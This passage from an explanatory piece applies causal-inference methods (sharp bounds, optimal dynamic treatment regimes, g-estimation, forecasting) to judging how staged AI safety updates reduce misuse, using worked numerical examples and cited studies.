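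The question of what would have happened if the developer had reversed the order of the updates may not have a definite answer. If the developer trained the second version from the first, reversing the order would have produced two models that nobody has trained.

*Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) presents a more cautious method that computes the lowest and highest average outcome consistent with the data. Where a combination of history and treatment never occurred, the method allows any possible outcome. It works backwards from the last stage to find the range for the whole plan. Suppose a plan would take 10 percent of cohorts into an unobserved combination, the other 90 percent would average 34, and misuse always lies between 0 and 100. Average misuse under the plan is then between 30.6 and 40.6. If the plan took every cohort into the unobserved combination, the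 range would be 0 to 100.

Questions about timing are often easier to answer than questions about order, because a staggered rollout includes cohorts that received the same update on different dates. Suppose an update lowers misuse by 12 in its first month, 8 in its second and 5 in its third, for a total of 25 over three months. If the developer had released it a month later, the total over the same three months would be 20. The delay loses the first month's reduction of 12, but the total is only 5 smaller because the update's effect has had less time to fade in the second and third months.

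This calculation assumes that the effect follows the same curve whenever the update starts. The analyst can check this for start dates within the rollout by comparing its waves, but not for dates outside it. For example, a developer that staggered an update over six weeks has little evidence about what would have happened if it had waited six months.

### A rule for when to update

A developer may want a rule that responds to traffic, such as "release the next update wherever probing is high", rather than a fixed schedule. Statisticians call such a rule a dynamic treatment regime. *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2025) describes the optimal regime as the one that would give the best average outcome if everyone followed it.

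Releasing every update everywhere would be the best rule if updates only reduced misuse, but they can also do harm, such as making the model refuse harmless requests. For the cohorts with rates of 60, 45, 50 and 40, suppose the developer judges the harm from the first update to be as bad as 13 cases of misuse per 100,000 conversations, and the harm from the second as bad as 7. Suppose also that, without the first update, the second lowers misuse by 14 in the half of the cohorts where probing is high and by 6 in the other half. With the first update, the second lowers misuse by 5 in every cohort.

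| Plan | Misuse | Cost of updates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| First only | 45 | 13 | 58 |
| Both | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Second only | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Second only, and only where probing is high | 53 | 3.5 | 56.5 |

Backward recursion finds the best rule by starting with the last decision. In cohorts that have the first update, the second would prevent 5 cases but impose a burden equivalent to 7, so the developer should withhold it. In cohorts without the first update, the developer should release the second only where probing is high. Given these choices for the second update, the total is 58 if the developer releases the first and 56.5 if it doesn't, so it should withhold the first.

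A developer that looked only at the ordinary blip would have decided differently, because the ordinary blip leaves out the better use the developer could have made of the second update. With "no further updates" as the reference regime, the first update lowers misuse by 15 at a cost of 13, an apparent gain of 2.

An optimal-regime structural nested mean model uses the best rule for releasing updates as the reference regime. The blip then compares releasing an update now with withholding it, assuming the developer follows the best rule from then on. The analyst does not know that rule in advance, so the method estimates it together with the blips. In the version that Shahn and colleagues describe, the analyst adjusts each cohort's outcome by subtracting the effect of the updates it received and adding the effect of the updates the best rule would have given it. The rest of g-estimation works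 as before. The outcome can be a weighted sum over several months, so a developer can count lasting reductions in misuse as well as immediate ones.

As with full release, the analyst is predicting what updates would do in cohorts that did not get them. Under parallel trends, this requires a much stronger assumption than estimating ordinary blips does. Trends must be parallel both without updates and under every release rule the developer might consider, and hidden reasons for a release must not change how well the update works.

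Assuming parallel trends both with and without the update amounts to assuming that the update has the same effect in both groups. In the earlier two-month example, misuse went from 80 to 73 in the updated cohorts and from 50 to 55 in the others. If trends would have been parallel without the update, misuse in the updated cohorts would have risen to 85, so the effect there was −12. If trends would also have been parallel with the update, misuse in the other cohorts would have fallen to 43 instead of rising to 55, so the effect there would also have been −12.

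For later months, Shahn and colleagues note that unequal effects could cancel out and leave the trends parallel, but they consider this implausible. They call the assumption that hidden confounders do not change effects "extremely strong". The assumption fails if the hidden reason was a tip about organized scammers and the update works mainly against organized scams. With the update, the other cohorts might then have fallen only from 55 to 52. If the update's harms offset a reduction of 7, a rule based on the −12 would send the update to cohorts where it does more harm than good.

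Two lines of research try to avoid this assumption. *On Multiple Robustness of Proximal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2025) estimates optimal rules using two recorded proxies for a hidden confounder, one linked to the treatment decision and one to the outcome. For scams, warnings from banks might serve as the first and fraud complaints to the police as the second. *Sharp Causal Bounds* can also compare rules by their best and worst cases. It suits temporary hidden causes, such as a news story that prompts a single release, but generally not a fraud ring that stays active for months.

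The surest way to check the rule is to apply it to a random set of cohorts and keep the rest on the old rule. This would also reveal reactions absent from past data. For example, users who realize that heavy probing leads to stricter refusals may spread their probing over more accounts.

### The next update

The hardest question is what effect a future update will have. Blips describe the effects of past updates on past users. The next update will have different training data and perhaps a different target, and it will reach users who have already learned from all the earlier ones. Its effect may therefore differ, even if the assumptions about past release decisions are correct.

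Forecasts can fail badly even when the treatment is nominally the same. According to the Medicaid estimates of Dukes and colleagues, a forecaster who relied on the 2014 expansions would have overestimated the first-year effect of the 2015 expansions almost threefold in counties with high unemployment.

The forecaster would also have been wrong about where the effects were largest, because the link between unemployment and the size of the effect reversed from one year to the next. This may be partly because different states expanded in the two years. In the data of Shahn and colleagues, 1,216 counties were in states that expanded in 2014, and only 113 in states that expanded in 2015. A developer that updates its easiest markets first would face the same problem.

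A forecast is more reasonable when a developer has separate estimates for many updates and the estimates are similar. Suppose six updates, in order of release, had immediate effects of −12, −9, −10, −4, −8 and −5, for an average of −8. If we ignore the error in each estimate and treat the updates as random draws from a normal distribution, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average effect is about −11 to −5. The interval for the next single update is much wider, from about −16 to just above 0. The developer can therefore be confident that its updates reduce misuse on average without knowing whether the next one will.

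The later effects are mostly smaller, perhaps because the first updates stopped the easiest misuse. A straight line fitted to the six effects predicts about −3.6 for the seventh update, less than half the size of the average. Six points are too few to tell a real decline from chance, so the developer should consider both the line's forecast and the average.

Test results for the new model can narrow the range if such tests have predicted past effects well. Suppose each past update reduced misuse by only 50 to 70 percent as much as it did in a replay of recent conversations, because some users found workarounds. A replay reduction of 12 for the next update would then suggest an effect between −6 and −8.4. A stable ratio is better evidence than stable effects, since it allows for some updates being stronger than others. But the ratio could still fall if the next update targets misuse by people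 who try harder to find workarounds.

The developer can test any such method on its own history by forecasting the fourth update's effect from the first three, then the fifth's from the first four, and comparing each forecast with the later estimate. It should write down the forecast for the next update before release, so that nobody can adjust the method afterwards to fit the result. If the developer staggers the release in random order, the first wave will soon provide a direct estimate of the new update's effect, which it can use instead of the forecast to decide whether to continue.
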